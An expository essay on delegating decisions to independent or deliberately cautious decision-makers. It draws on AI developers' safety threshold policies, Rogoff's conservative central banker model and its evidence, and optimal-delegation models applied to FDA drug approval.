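# Delegating judgment to independent or safety-biased decision-makers instead of fixed rules

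## Appointing a decider instead of writing a rule

Delegating judgment means giving a decision to a chosen person or body instead of making it oneself or fixing the answer in advance by a rule. A drinker who hands his car keys to a friend at the start of a party does this, and so does a parliament that lets a central bank set interest rates. The one who would otherwise decide is the principal, and the one who receives the decision is the delegate. The principal gives the delegate a decision right, which is the recognised power to settle a question that no rule or contract has settled in advance. People often delegate because they lack time or knowledge. A less obvious reason is that they expect to choose badly themselves when the moment comes.

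The AI company Anthropic promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of commitments, to apply stricter safeguards to any model that reached certain dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help people make biological weapons. Anthropic reported that an earlier model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was far enough below that threshold but had improved somewhat on tasks that stand in for steps towards such a weapon. In May 2025 the company could not be sure whether its next model, Claude Opus 4, was still far enough below it. Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards anyway, and announced at the same time that it had "not yet determined" whether the model required them.

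Further testing left the level of risk uncertain. The following February, Anthropic (2026) wrote that its models now passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. Passing those tests did not show that the risk was high either. The company had supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models had been released by the time such studies ended.

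Someone still has to make the threshold determination, which is the finding that a model has, or has not, reached a level that calls for stronger safeguards or a halt. Under Anthropic's policy, the stricter safeguards applied by default if the company had not yet determined that a model was "sufficiently far" below the line. But the company also had to judge how far was sufficient, and it wanted to release the model. In 2025 it made the cautious choice, and it later described the burden as reasonable. That choice is weak evidence of what the same people would decide if the cautious choice meant stopping work on their best model.

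### Promises that their makers have reason to break

A plan is time-inconsistent when it is the planner's best choice when announced but no longer the best when it is time to act. The classic account is *Rules Rather than Discretion*, by the economists Kydland and Prescott (1977), and its simplest example is a flood plain.

Suppose that everyone would be better off if nobody built houses on a flood plain, and the government announces that it won't pay for dams or levees there. If people believed this, they would live somewhere else. But they can foresee that once enough houses stand on the plain, protecting them will be better than letting them flood, and the government will protect them. So people build the houses, and the army engineers then build the levees.

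By the time the government pays for the levees, the houses already exist and levees are the best option left. Its decision can no longer influence where people build, so the government ignores that influence, even though it was the whole reason for the announcement. Kydland and Prescott insist that policymakers need not be "stupid or evil", or even short-sighted, for this to happen. In *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, Stokey (2003) stressed how surprising this was. People have always complained about greedy rulers and conflicting interests, but here the problem appears in a society of identical households.

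The result mattered because it answered an objection to the older case for rules. Milton Friedman had argued for rules because policymakers know too little about the size and timing of their actions' effects. The objection, as Stanley Fischer described it in 1988, is that if a policy is good, a government with discretion can simply choose it, so discretion looks at least as good as any rule. Kydland and Prescott's answer is that a government with discretion will not choose the good policy when the time comes, and that everyone knows this beforehand.

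A developer's safety promise can likewise bring some of its benefits early and require its main sacrifice, a delay or a halt, later, when the developer already has much of that benefit. Anthropic hoped that its policy would push its own staff to build safeguards faster and lead other companies to adopt similar policies. Declaring that a model had crossed one of the policy's higher thresholds would have required the company to pause or slow down alone. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the policy's third version, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), an essay that speaks for him and not for Anthropic, that he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that the models lacked the relevant capabilities, or that the safeguards were on track to be strong enough. He does not think that the company made unreasonable calls. This is one insider's testimony, offered in defence of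 dropping the old commitments, so it should not carry too much weight alone, but it is what the theory would lead one to expect.

Not every abandoned promise is a case of time inconsistency. Karnofsky argues that the implied promise to pause unilaterally was never a good idea, because rivals would have carried on and the public would have gained little. If he is right, the plan was already a mistake when it was announced, and changing it was a case of learning. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that outsiders cannot easily distinguish sensible adaptation from backsliding unless a company logs its changes and gives reasons. They compared the published safety policies of twelve AI developers and found that some commitments had weakened between versions without a clear justification.

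### What nobody could write down

Even if the developer were never tempted to break its promise, the promise would not cover every situation, because the people who wrote it could not describe them all in advance.

The economist Oliver Hart based a theory of who should own what on this observation. Hart (2017) writes in *Incomplete Contracts and Control* that real contracts are "poorly worded, ambiguous, and leave out important things". He gives the example of a power plant that sets up next to a coal mine and signs a long-term contract for coal. The plant needs pure coal, but coal can contain many impurities, and it is hard to specify in advance what purity means. Ten years later, the impurity that matters turns out to be ash. High-ash coal costs the plant more to burn and the mine less to produce, and the mine may be entitled to deliver it.

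An agreement like this, which cannot cover every situation, is an incomplete contract. Hart and his collaborator Sanford Grossman saw that incomplete contracts, unlike complete ones, raise the question of who has the right to decide what the contract leaves out. According to the Nobel Prize's *Popular information* (2016), parties who cannot specify what to do must instead specify who decides when they disagree.

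Laws have the same problem as contracts. In his 1986 conference paper *Social Institutions for Overcoming Monetary Policy Credibility Problems*, Rogoff considers writing a rule for the money supply into the constitution. A rule that kept prices steady might work tolerably well most of the time, but one would probably want to suspend it in wartime. The drafters would then have to define war and specify how to set the money supply afterward. They could add more detail, but a more complicated law is harder for anyone outside the government to monitor. If they instead include a vague clause for unforeseen events, somebody will abuse it.

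AI developers have run into different kinds of gaps in their rules. When Anthropic wrote its policy in 2023, it left the safeguards for the most capable future models largely undefined because nobody yet knew what to write. In March 2025, according to its published version history, it added a threshold for models that could substantially help the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states, and split its existing threshold for automated AI research into two. These gaps resemble the one in the coal contract, and better drafting can fill some of them as knowledge improves. With Claude Opus 4, the company had already written the threshold, but the evidence could not show whether the model met it. Anticipating more situations would not solve that problem, because it comes from the lack of a conclusive test.

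Temptation and incompleteness would each be manageable alone, but they are harder to handle together. A principal who could foresee everything could write a detailed rule and follow it, and one who could trust their later self could leave every decision open. When a principal can do neither, any clause loose enough to allow for a real surprise also lets them escape a promise that has merely become inconvenient.

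### Rule, discretion or delegate

Kydland and Prescott themselves recommended a fixed rule that is simple, so that everyone notices when a policymaker deviates, and slow to change. They suggested that Congress might legislate rules for money and taxes that take effect only after two years. Patent law already takes this approach, with governments setting the length of a patent in advance. Once an invention exists, society would benefit from letting everyone copy it, but few people seriously propose this because it would discourage future inventors.

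A fixed commitment that was wise when somebody wrote it can later require the wrong thing, and Karnofsky thinks this happens more often than he used to believe. He reports that people who consider a requirement unreasonable may work to meet its letter instead of its purpose, and that safety staff can end up serving the policy when something else is more urgent. Rules also leave some decisions to people. Kydland and Prescott would allow quick changes in emergencies, so somebody must decide what counts as an emergency. Similarly, a rule such as "stop if the model is dangerous" fixes the consequence but leaves somebody to judge whether the model is dangerous. The harsher the consequence, the stronger a developer's incentive to interpret the tests favorably.

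The opposite course is to keep one's own discretion, meaning the freedom to decide case by case within whatever limits apply. This keeps all the flexibility but gives up credibility, because people who expect the principal to give way will act on that expectation, as the builders on the flood plain did. Rogoff shows that a government may keep its word without being legally bound to if it believes that breaking it once would make people trust it less later. But he warns that such reputations are fragile, since they depend on what the public happens to believe. Karnofsky's preferred arrangement for AI developers is close to this. He wants public goals and regular risk reports, with embarrassment as the main penalty for falling short, and he says that it should be "hard to change good policies for bad reasons". Even a reader who agrees can ask who decides which reasons are good and which are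 bad.

Many documents that look like rules still leave their authors with discretion. Stelling and colleagues found that most of the twelve developers used wording such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for steps as serious as pausing development, and that it was often unclear who had the final say or a veto. They assessed what the companies had written down, not what they do in practice, but a reader still cannot predict much from such a policy.

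Appointing a delegate is meant to keep case-by-case judgment but take it away from the party facing the temptation. Economists moved in this direction after 1977. Fixed rules restrict a government when unexpected events strike. According to the Nobel Prize's *Popular information* (2004), later research on monetary policy therefore concentrated on changing institutions, and countries such as New Zealand and Sweden gave the decisions to independent central bankers with a price-stability objective set in advance. This arrangement uses a rule for the goal and a delegate for the decisions.

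The principal gives up some control. The delegate will sometimes refuse what the principal badly wants, and will sometimes be wrong to refuse. The arrangement also has to survive these refusals. Rogoff takes seriously the objection that a central bank is a "mere veil", which the government will overrule as soon as the bank seriously opposes it. If so, a government that was tempted to break its promise will instead be tempted to sack the person who keeps it. Rogoff answers in part that revoking a charter takes time and that legislators are rarely unanimous, so those who like the delegate's decision can stall. Even a commitment of a year or two may be useful. He admits that the theory of such delays was unfinished.

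### Preferences, information and insulation

People who call for an independent decider may want a delegate with different preferences, better information, or protection from pressure. A delegate can have any one of these qualities without the others.

A delegate's bias is a stable difference between what the delegate wants and what the principal wants, and it can be the reason for the appointment. A conservative delegate is someone the principal chooses because they weigh one danger more heavily than the principal does, such as a central banker who minds inflation more than the legislature does. The principal need not think these preferences are better in general, only that they counteract a mistake the principal expects to make. In practice, nobody can observe another person's preferences directly. Rogoff replied to critics who raised this problem that a candidate's career, friends and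 past statements give some indication, which is enough to improve the choice.

The logic is nearly reversed when the reason for delegating is information. A principal who needs someone to interpret a difficult test would ideally find an expert who knows more and wants exactly the same things. Bias is then only a drawback, because it distorts the expert's advice. The expert is also hard to check, because the principal lacks the knowledge the expert was appointed for.

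An insulated delegate might share the principal's aims and know no more than the principal, but still decide differently because nobody can easily punish them for the answer. A charter that takes time to revoke, a salary that does not depend on the product's release, and a long term of office all give some of this protection. Rogoff notes that long terms also give office-holders a reason to look further ahead. Stelling and colleagues found little insulation of this kind among AI developers. Seven of the twelve scored zero on involving internal auditors, and the median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was also zero. They argue that such mechanisms help keep commercial pressure from overriding safety in other dangerous industries.

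Whether a principal needs a decider with expertise, independence or a bias towards safety depends on what is going wrong. Suppose Anthropic had handed the finding on Claude Opus 4 to somebody else. An outside biologist might have read the tests better than the company's staff, but Karnofsky reports that there was still no compelling evidence of high risk after more than nine months and a well-resourced randomised trial, so expertise alone could not have settled the decision. A panel with secure tenure could have announced an unwelcome answer with less risk to its members, but it would still have had to reach one. With such thin evidence, much would have depended on whether the members were more afraid of holding back a harmless model or of releasing a dangerous one.

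## Central banks: a delegate more averse to inflation than the public

Economists have worked out how much more averse to inflation than the public a central banker should be. A central bank controls a country's money supply and, through interest rates, strongly influences how fast prices rise. Rogoff (1985), in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, showed that society can gain from appointing a conservative central banker, who puts "too large" a weight on keeping inflation steady. He also showed that this bias can be excessive, even when the banker is appointed to solve an inflation problem.

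### Where the inflation bias comes from

A simplified version of the model is enough to get the result. Events happen in a fixed order. Firms and workers sign wage contracts, guessing how fast prices will rise. Then the economy suffers a shock that nobody foresaw, such as a jump in the price of oil. Last, whoever controls the money supply sees the shock and chooses the rate of inflation. If prices rise faster than the contracts assumed, labour becomes cheap relative to what firms can charge, so they hire more people and produce more. In symbols:

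y = (π − πᵉ) + ε

Here y is output measured from its natural level, the level it settles at when inflation matches expectations. Inflation is π, expected inflation is πᵉ, and the shock ε averages zero.

Society dislikes inflation, and it also dislikes output that differs from what it would like. Its loss is:

L = π² + λ(y − k)²

Because the misses are squared, one big miss counts for more than several small ones. λ is the weight society gives to output, and k is how far above the natural level society wants output to be. One reason to want more than the natural level is that income taxes can leave employment too low, a point Rogoff credits to the economists Robert Barro and David Gordon. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare set out nearly the same model and trace the whole inflation problem to this wish for extra output.

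Now let the person in charge give output a weight w, which equals λ if society decides for itself. The wage contracts already exist, so this person takes πᵉ as given and adds inflation until a little more would do as much harm as good:

π = w(k − y)

Firms and workers can work this out too. They may guess wrong in any one year but not on average, so output averages its natural level and expected inflation must be πᵉ = wk. Putting that back into the equations gives:

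π = wk − wε/(1 + w)

y = ε/(1 + w)

The term wk is the inflation bias. It brings society no extra output on average, because k has dropped out of the equation for output. If λ and k are both 1, inflation averages one point, and average output is the same as it would be with no inflation. Yet the decider would break a promise of zero inflation if people believed it. A little inflation would do very little harm, since the loss depends on the square of inflation, and it would raise output, which society badly wants. Expected inflation therefore rises until actual inflation is harmful enough that the decider no longer wants to push it higher. This is the same time inconsistency as in the flood plain example, with wage contracts in place of houses.

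### How cautious the delegate should be

When the delegate's weight on output, w, is below society's weight, λ, the inflation bias shrinks in proportion to w. This is the purpose of the appointment, but the delegate also does less to cushion output against shocks.

If society responded to a bad shock of −1 in the example itself, it would let inflation go to 1.5, and output would fall by 0.5. A delegate with a weight of 0.31 would allow inflation of only about 0.55, and output would fall by 0.76. Under a strict rule of zero inflation, output would fall by the full 1. Society would ideally have inflation of 0.5 and a fall in output of 0.5, which is its own response to the shock without the useless extra point of inflation.

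Averaging over all the shocks that might arrive gives society's expected loss, where σ² is the variance of the shock (its average squared size):

λk² + w²k² + σ²(λ + w²)/(1 + w)²

The choice of delegate does not affect λk², the cost of wanting more output than the economy can deliver on average. The cost of the inflation bias is w²k². The remaining cost comes from shocks and is lowest when the delegate's weight equals society's.

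Rogoff uses this last fact to show that some conservatism is always better than none. If a delegate who shares society's preferences becomes slightly more averse to inflation, average inflation falls, and the response to shocks barely worsens because it was already the best one. At the other extreme, if a delegate who cares only about inflation starts to care very slightly about output, average inflation rises a little above zero. This adds only the square of a small number to society's loss, and the better response to shocks is worth much more. The best delegate is therefore always between these two. The best weight solves k²w(1 + w)³ = σ²(λ − w), and the table shows what it achieves when λ and k are both 1.

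| Arrangement | Expected loss, shock variance 1 | Expected loss, shock variance 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Society's own discretion | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| Rule of zero inflation | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| Best delegate | about 1.73 (weight 0.31) | about 3.47 (weight 0.53) |
| Ideal contingent rule | 1.5 | 3.0 |

The ideal contingent rule keeps inflation at zero on average but prescribes the response to each shock that society itself considers best. It serves as a benchmark. To use it, someone would have to list the shocks in advance and hold the government to that list.

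Discretion does better than the rigid rule when the variance of the shocks is above 2, and worse when it is below. So even in a model this simple, neither rules nor discretion is better in general. The choice depends on how large the shocks are relative to the temptation to inflate. Two governments equally tempted to inflate could reasonably choose opposite arrangements if one faces more volatile oil prices.

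The delegate beats both at either variance, and choosing the wrong delegate adds fairly little to the loss. Suppose society expects small shocks, appoints someone with a weight of 0.31, and then faces large ones. Its expected loss is about 3.65, compared with 3.47 under the delegate best suited to large shocks and 5.0 under a rigid rule chosen on the same mistaken forecast. In the reverse case, a delegate chosen for large shocks who faces small ones gives a loss of about 1.83, still better than the rule's 2.0. An AI developer that has little idea how often its danger tests will give wrong results is in a similar position, since it cannot tell whether a fixed stopping rule would suit the surprises it will face.

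All this assumes that the principal can find such a person and leave them alone. In his 1986 paper, Rogoff describes a Congress that, once wages are set, sincerely wishes the banker would cut interest rates, and complains. It reappoints the banker anyway, because the public will expect less inflation next year if the same person is in charge. Rogoff also describes how an extreme banker could do real damage. A country that must prepare for war may need inflation to reduce the real value of its debts, and a banker who cares only about prices would refuse to create it.

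### A contract or a target instead of a temperament

Rogoff's delegate reduces the inflation bias by being more averse to inflation than the public, but that aversion also distorts the delegate's other decisions. Two later proposals tried to remove the bias without distorting the response to shocks.

Walsh (1995), in *Optimal Contracts for Central Bankers*, proposed tying the central banker's pay to inflation. In the simple model, a banker who has exactly society's preferences and is charged a fee of 2λk for each point of inflation chooses π = −λy, which means zero inflation on average and the ideal response to every shock. The expected losses in the example fall to 1.5 and 3.0, the same as under the ideal rule. A constant fee works because the temptation to chase extra output adds the same amount to the benefit of each point of inflation, whatever the shock, and the fee cancels that amount.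 The principal needs to know how large the shocks are to choose a conservative delegate, but not to set this fee. Walsh's result also holds when the bank has information that nobody else has.

In *Optimal Inflation Targets, ‘Conservative’ Central Banks, and Linear Inflation Contracts*, Svensson (1995) proposes that the government set the bank's inflation target below the rate it wants, by exactly the amount of the bias, instead of imposing a fee. If the best rate is 2 per cent and the bias is one point, the official target should be 1 per cent, and the bank will overshoot to 2 per cent on average. This is mathematically equivalent to Walsh's fee, because lowering the target inside the squared term adds a constant penalty for each point of inflation. Svensson concluded that a bank with a suitably low target does better than Rogoff's conservative banker, who makes output and unemployment swing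 more than they should. He admitted that inflation would usually exceed such a target and that the target might not be fully believed, but thought it looked much easier to introduce than a contract.

Svensson's own paper shows that a constant fee or target is not enough when unemployment persists, as it often does. A bad year then leaves more people out of work in the next one, so the temptation to inflate varies with the state of the economy, and a constant fee or target removes only the average bias. The ideal result then requires a target that changes with conditions, given to a bank that also puts extra weight on inflation, as Rogoff's banker does.

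In *Rogoff's "conservative" central banker restored*, Herrendorf and Lockwood reached a similar conclusion by letting wage-setters learn something about the shock before they sign contracts. In the simple model, if everyone can see a bad year coming, people expect the bank to inflate in response and write that inflation into their contracts. The bank then can't cushion the part of the shock that people foresaw, because that would take surprise inflation. It inflates anyway, for no gain, and by an amount that varies each year with the news. A fixed fee cannot cancel a temptation that keeps changing, but a lower weight on output shrinks it every year. So a conservative delegate can be worth having even if the government also uses a contract or a target.

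The strength of this defence depends on how fully the government can specify the delegate's instructions. Herrendorf and Lockwood called the conservative banker "optimal" in their working paper, but in the published version they say only that one "can be desirable", and only if the government cannot adjust the instructions to every circumstance and cannot remove the moving bias some other way. A government that could adjust its instructions that fully would hardly need a delegate. In practice the condition will usually hold, so their result is more useful than the careful wording suggests.

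Contracts and targets are also harder to design when the principal doesn't know what the banker wants. Beetsma and Jensen, in *Inflation Targets and Contracts with Uncertain Central Banker Preferences*, found that the best simple contract then beats the best target, and that a combination does better than either. *Incentive schemes for central bankers under uncertainty*, a 1998 Bank of England paper, also finds that the contract beats the target, because uncertainty about the banker's preferences makes inflation vary more under a target. If the banker is known to want something different from society, according to *Recent Central-Bank Reforms and the Role of Price Stability*, the ideal contract needs more complicated incentives than a simple penalty for inflation.

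*Two Fallacies Concerning Central Bank Independence* (1995) argues that a central bank can decline to chase extra output and still respond to shocks, so there is no necessary trade-off between flexibility and commitment. It also argues that contracts merely move the temptation to the government that must enforce them. In the simple model, the inflation bias does vanish if the central banker acts as if k were zero. The two sides disagree about whether a person under pressure can reliably do that.

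Walsh's and Svensson's proposals both hold the delegate accountable for the inflation rate, which outsiders can check. Without such a measure, the government could neither charge Walsh's fee nor tell whether the bank had hit Svensson's target. Rogoff's approach depends less on a measure of success, because a principal without a good one can still look for a person with a known leaning, though the principal has to trust that the leaning is about right.

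### What the inflation record shows

If the theory is right, countries with more independent central banks should have lower inflation, about the same average output, and perhaps larger swings in output. Alesina and Summers (1993), in *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance*, compared sixteen members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. They found that inflation was lower and steadier where the central bank was more independent. They found little effect on the level or variability of growth, unemployment or real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates.

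According to the Congressional Research Service's *Central Bank Independence and Economic Performance* (2007), a review for the US Congress, Alesina and Summers used data from 1955 to 1988. They scored each bank by averaging two older indices. One of these, by the economists Grilli, Masciandaro and Tabellini, counts yes-or-no features of a bank's legal position, such as whether someone other than the government appoints its head and whether the government can borrow from it automatically. Germany scored 13 on that index and Switzerland 12, compared with 5 for Italy and Spain and 3 for New Zealand. In the 1970s prices rose by about 5 per cent a year in Germany and Switzerland, 12.5 in Italy, 14.1 in Spain and 11.4 in New Zealand. Japan is an exception, since its bank scored only 6 but it had the lowest inflation in the 1980s of the eighteen countries that the review tabulates.

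Alesina and Summers drew their conclusions from scatter diagrams, without controlling for other possible causes of inflation. They also averaged across the years before and after the early 1970s, when many countries gave up fixed exchange rates. A country that ties its currency to another's has much less control over its own inflation, however independent its central bank is by law. When the economist Jeffrey Fuhrer repeated their comparison in 1997, independence alone accounted for only about 8 per cent of the variation in inflation, and the relationship was no longer statistically significant once he controlled for other economic conditions. But in the same year, Campillo and Miron found a large and significant effect in eighteen high-income countries from 1973 to 1994, after controlling for political instability, openness to trade and income. Their dates avoid the mixture of exchange-rate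 systems, which is a reason to give their result more weight.

The components of the indices matter more for delegation than this dispute over significance. The Congressional Research Service reports that when researchers separated them, limits on lending to the government accounted for most of the link with lower inflation. Rules about who appoints the governor, and for how long, had a negligible effect. If that is right, much of the early evidence that economists cite for independent judgment is evidence for a simple ban on printing money to cover the government's deficit. That doesn't refute Rogoff, whose argument is about the delegate's preferences rather than the length of their contract, but it does mean the indices were a poor test of his theory.

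Alesina and Summers found that countries with more independent central banks had lower inflation without larger swings in output. This also fits poorly with the model, in which a conservative banker lowers inflation but leaves output more exposed to shocks. Perhaps the extra swings were too small to detect with sixteen data points, or perhaps the independent banks had low inflation for some reason other than a conservative leader.

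Posen (1995), in *Declarations Are Not Enough*, offered such a reason. He argues that where banks and other financial firms are united and politically effective, they obtain an independent central bank and then defend it when fighting inflation becomes painful. These firms tend to lose from inflation, advise governments on monetary policy, and supply some of the candidates for governor. In a more general version of his objection, a country whose public hates inflation will have both low inflation and an independent central bank, even if neither causes the other.

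He began with studies finding that lowering inflation caused no less unemployment under independent central banks, and even seemed to cause more. This doesn't fit the usual explanation that independence works by making a bank's promises believable, since believable promises should let the bank lower inflation with less unemployment. Some people therefore lose from the arrangement and will press the government to undo it, so others have to want it enough to resist them.

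To test this, Posen measured financial opposition to inflation without asking bankers for their opinions. He expected the opposition to be stronger where the same banks could do every kind of financial business, where the central bank did not also supervise them, where the country was a federation, and where few parties sat in parliament. He compared this measure with independence and inflation in seventeen OECD countries between 1950 and 1989, and then in a larger group that included fifteen developing countries. Both independence and inflation varied with it as he predicted. He concluded that reform in a country without the right political support may not reduce inflation for long.

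The central bank still matters in Posen's account, because financial firms cannot bargain over the price level directly and need an institution with the expertise and legal standing to act. He thinks that effective opposition to inflation and an independent bank are enough together, but that neither is enough alone. Posen also quotes a suggestion by the political economist Susanne Lohmann that, in practice, choosing Rogoff's banker might mean deliberately letting the financial community capture the central bank, so that its decisions come to serve bankers. On that view, a principal who wants a delegate with a useful bias may have to rely on an interest group that will also have other aims.

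More recent work tries to establish cause by following countries before and after they changed their laws, instead of comparing averages across countries. Athanasopoulos, Masciandaro and Romelli (2025), in *Long run inflation*, estimated how inflation moved at successive intervals after a change in independence. The effect was much larger in the long run than in the short run and, contrary to most earlier work, larger in developing countries. Governments often reform their central banks after a bout of high inflation, which might have faded anyway, so the study also used instrumental variables, a method that looks for changes in independence that did not result from inflation. The results were similar. This answers Posen better than a scatter diagram does, though it depends on the instrument being valid.

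Jung, Romelli and Farvaque (2025), in *Do central bank reforms lead to more monetary discipline?*, examine how independence would bring inflation down, looking at discipline (roughly, the bank's restraint in creating money) and credibility. The research behind their brief found that larger reforms took about ten years to have their full effect on discipline, and that reforms worked better in democracies and in countries that had not reversed earlier ones. The delay is a political problem because a government that appoints a cautious delegate may face several elections before the benefits are plain. The dependence on democracy and on keeping the reform in place is also consistent with Posen's point that somebody has to defend the bank. Overall, the newer evidence makes it more likely that independence itself reduces inflation, at least where a government honours it, but offers much less support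 for or against Rogoff's view that the person in charge should be more averse to inflation than the public.

### A task without an inflation figure

Many central banks are also responsible for keeping the financial system from collapsing. In an April speech, *Central bank independence*, Bank of England governor Andrew Bailey (2026) argued that independence is less robust for this role than for controlling inflation, although the reason for delegating is much the same. Governments want a stable system, but they can be tempted to relax standards to get more lending and growth now.

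Monetary policy can be judged against one number. In Britain, the government sets an inflation target and the Bank of England decides how to reach it, so anyone can compare actual inflation with the target. Financial stability is harder to judge because it has many dimensions and means the absence of a crisis. Bailey says that it is difficult to find a firm basis for the line between acceptable risk and potential instability, and that success "comes when nothing happens". A decade without a crisis might mean that the regulator did well, that the rules were needlessly strict, or that the system was lucky.

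He adds that the work consists of many separate measures, each of which affects somebody's business. No single measure may be essential, even if the whole set is, so a bank that lobbies against one can always say that dropping it would do little harm. The lobbying also grows as the last crisis recedes, which is when a regulator most needs to build up defences for the next one. Bailey gives the current debate over how much capital banks must hold as an example. In another speech in September, *The institutional form of independent central banks*, Bailey (2026) noted that critics accuse central banks of being too close to finance while financial firms complain that regulation has gone too far. He conceded that attacks from both sides don't prove the regulator right. When such an argument is about monetary policy, inflation figures can settle at least part of it.

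Bailey runs an independent central bank and has an obvious interest in defending its powers, but his point about measurement makes the case for his own institution harder to prove. The point also applies to AI. A delegate who decides whether a model is too dangerous to release has no equivalent of the inflation rate, and if the delegate holds the model back, there is no public release to show whether it would have caused a disaster. Under a contract like Walsh's, the penalty could depend only on the disaster itself, which may come too rarely or too late to discipline anyone. Appointing a conservative delegate is easier to carry over to AI, because that method works through the person's preferences. But without a measured outcome, neither the principal nor the public can easily tell a well-chosen bias from an excessive one.

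Bailey proposes giving both of the central bank's jobs a single objective, protecting the value of money. Monetary policy would protect its real value, or what a pound can buy, while financial stability policy would protect its nominal value, so that a pound in one bank account is always worth the same as a pound in another. This would give regulators a more definite goal than the absence of a crisis, though it still wouldn't supply an annual figure. The objective may also be too narrow, because much of today's lending happens outside banks, through firms whose investors should expect to bear losses. Trouble at these firms can spread to the banks that supply them with cash. Bailey leaves open how far an independent central bank's powers over this wider system should extend, and says the bank has an even greater duty to explain its decisions there than in monetary policy.

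## Drug approval: how much freedom to give a cautious expert

A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States must first convince the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the drug works and that its dangers are acceptable. Few members of Congress can evaluate a clinical trial, so Congress, the principal, leaves these decisions to the doctors and statisticians at the FDA, its delegate. The principal in the central-bank model deliberately chooses a delegate more cautious than itself, whereas Congress wants the FDA's knowledge and probably gets some caution with it, intended or not.

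### Mistakes that make the news

The FDA can approve a drug that is useless or harmful, or it can refuse or delay a drug that would have helped. FEE's *A Deadly Caution* (2015), an opinion piece from a free-market foundation, describes how the public treats these mistakes differently. When the FDA approves a bad drug, people can identify some of the victims, and newspapers write about them. The people who die because it holds up a good drug lie in what the piece calls an "invisible graveyard", and most of them never knew the drug existed.

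The political scientist Daniel Carpenter has studied how the FDA's concern for its reputation affects its decisions. In *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) describe an agency that wants to protect its long-run reputation for reliable expertise, and some of whose errors are easier for outsiders to observe than others. They note that when the FDA turns a drug down just before a deadline, it often hands the work back to the company, at much less risk to its own reputation. The agency can also be cautious by delaying a decision instead of refusing a drug. From the 1970s to the 1990s, its critics complained mainly that it took too long over the drugs it did approve.

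This is a good reason to expect the FDA to ask for more evidence than a well-informed public would want, but it doesn't prove that the FDA does so. Drug companies and organised patient groups push hard in the other direction, and their pressure might cancel or even outweigh the agency's caution.

### Freedom up to a ceiling

Suppose the FDA is a little too cautious. How much freedom should it have? *Benefiting from Bias* (Ball and Gao, 2023) traces the modern form of this question to the economist Bengt Holmström, who posed it in 1977. In his model, the principal can't reward the delegate for good results and can only announce which decisions are allowed. The delegate then looks at the case and picks the allowed decision they like best.

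In a simple example, the strictness of drug review runs from 0, where the agency approves a drug on thin evidence, to 1, where it demands the longest and largest trials. The right level differs from drug to drug, and the principal knows only that every level is equally likely. The delegate knows the right level but always wants review to be 0.1 stricter. The principal's loss is the square of the gap between the actual level and the right one.

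If the principal sets one fixed level for all drugs, the best choice is 0.5, and the expected loss is 1/12, or about 0.083. A delegate with full freedom sets the level 0.1 too high for every drug, so the loss is 0.1², or 0.010. Full delegation therefore removes 88 per cent of the loss.

The principal can do slightly better by allowing any level up to 0.9. If the right level is below 0.8, the delegate is still 0.1 too strict. Above 0.8, the delegate wants to exceed the ceiling but has to stop at 0.9. The delegate is therefore less than 0.1 too strict when the right level is between 0.8 and 0.9, exactly right at 0.9, and slightly too lax for the few drugs that need a higher level. The average loss across this top fifth of cases is a third of what it was, so the overall average loss is 0.8 × 0.01 plus 0.2 × 0.0033, or about 0.0087.

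Ball and Gao's general rule is to set the ceiling at the level the principal would choose if they knew only that the delegate had hit it. Here the delegate hits the ceiling when the right level is between 0.8 and 1, so the best ceiling is the middle of that range, 0.9. With a bias of b, the best ceiling is 1 − b and the expected loss is b² − 4b³/3. A more biased delegate therefore gets less freedom. At a bias of 0.5, the ceiling is 0.5 and the delegate always wants at least that much, so the result is the same as if the principal had fixed the level.

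With a cautious delegate, the useful limit is a maximum on how strict the approval standard can be. A minimum standard is unnecessary because this delegate never wants to be too lax, though a legislature worried about dangerous drugs would naturally write one.

In the example, the ceiling reduces the loss much less than delegating does, but the ceiling matters more as the bias grows. At a bias of 0.3, full freedom gives a loss of 0.09, which is higher than the loss from the fixed level, and a ceiling of 0.7 reduces it to 0.054.

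Later economists studied how much the result depends on these simplifying assumptions. Melumad and Shibano showed in 1991 that allowing a range of decisions is still best when the bias varies with the case, as long as it doesn't change too fast. If it does, the principal should allow only two decisions. In *Optimal delegation* (2008), Alonso and Matouschek worked out the best set of allowed decisions for a much wider class of problems and found that a single range is best when the two parties' preferences are close enough.

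All of these results assume that the principal knows how often each kind of case will come up, but with a new kind of product they may have no idea. *Delegation without Priors* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) looks for the rule that minimizes the loss in the worst possible case. Under that rule, the delegate can choose a low default decision or anything within a higher range, but nothing in the gap between them. The principal sets the limits of the range partly at random. The delegate leaves the default only when the case is strong enough to justify a decision above the gap. For a delegate with a bias of 0.1, this rule improves on full freedom by only about a hundredth of one per cent, but at a bias of 0.5 it cuts the worst loss from 0.25 to about 0.17. An agency that used it would have trouble explaining to patients why its limits were set partly at random.

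### Asking for advice and keeping the last word

The principal might prefer to hear the expert out and then decide. In the example, this leads to about three times the loss of giving the expert full freedom, even though it sounds safer.

Both sides know the expert is biased. If the principal followed every recommendation, the expert could recommend 0.1 more than the right level and get what they want. The principal knows this and adjusts the recommendation down, so the expert exaggerates further. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that an adviser in this position reports only which broad category the case falls into.

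With a bias of 0.1, the expert reports one of two categories, "lenient" when the right level is below 0.3 and "strict" when it is above. The principal, who learns only the category, picks its midpoint, which is 0.15 or 0.65. The boundary must be at 0.3 because an expert who sees a right level of 0.3 wants 0.4, which is halfway between 0.15 and 0.65, and so is indifferent between the two reports. The expert prefers to say "lenient" below the boundary and "strict" above it, so the principal can believe both reports. The expected loss is (0.3³ + 0.7³)/12, or about 0.031.

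| Arrangement | Strictness that results | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed level | 0.5 | 0.083 |
| Expert advises, principal decides | 0.15 or 0.65 | 0.031 |
| Expert decides freely | right level plus 0.1 | 0.010 |
| Expert decides, up to a ceiling | right level plus 0.1, but at most 0.9 | 0.0087 |

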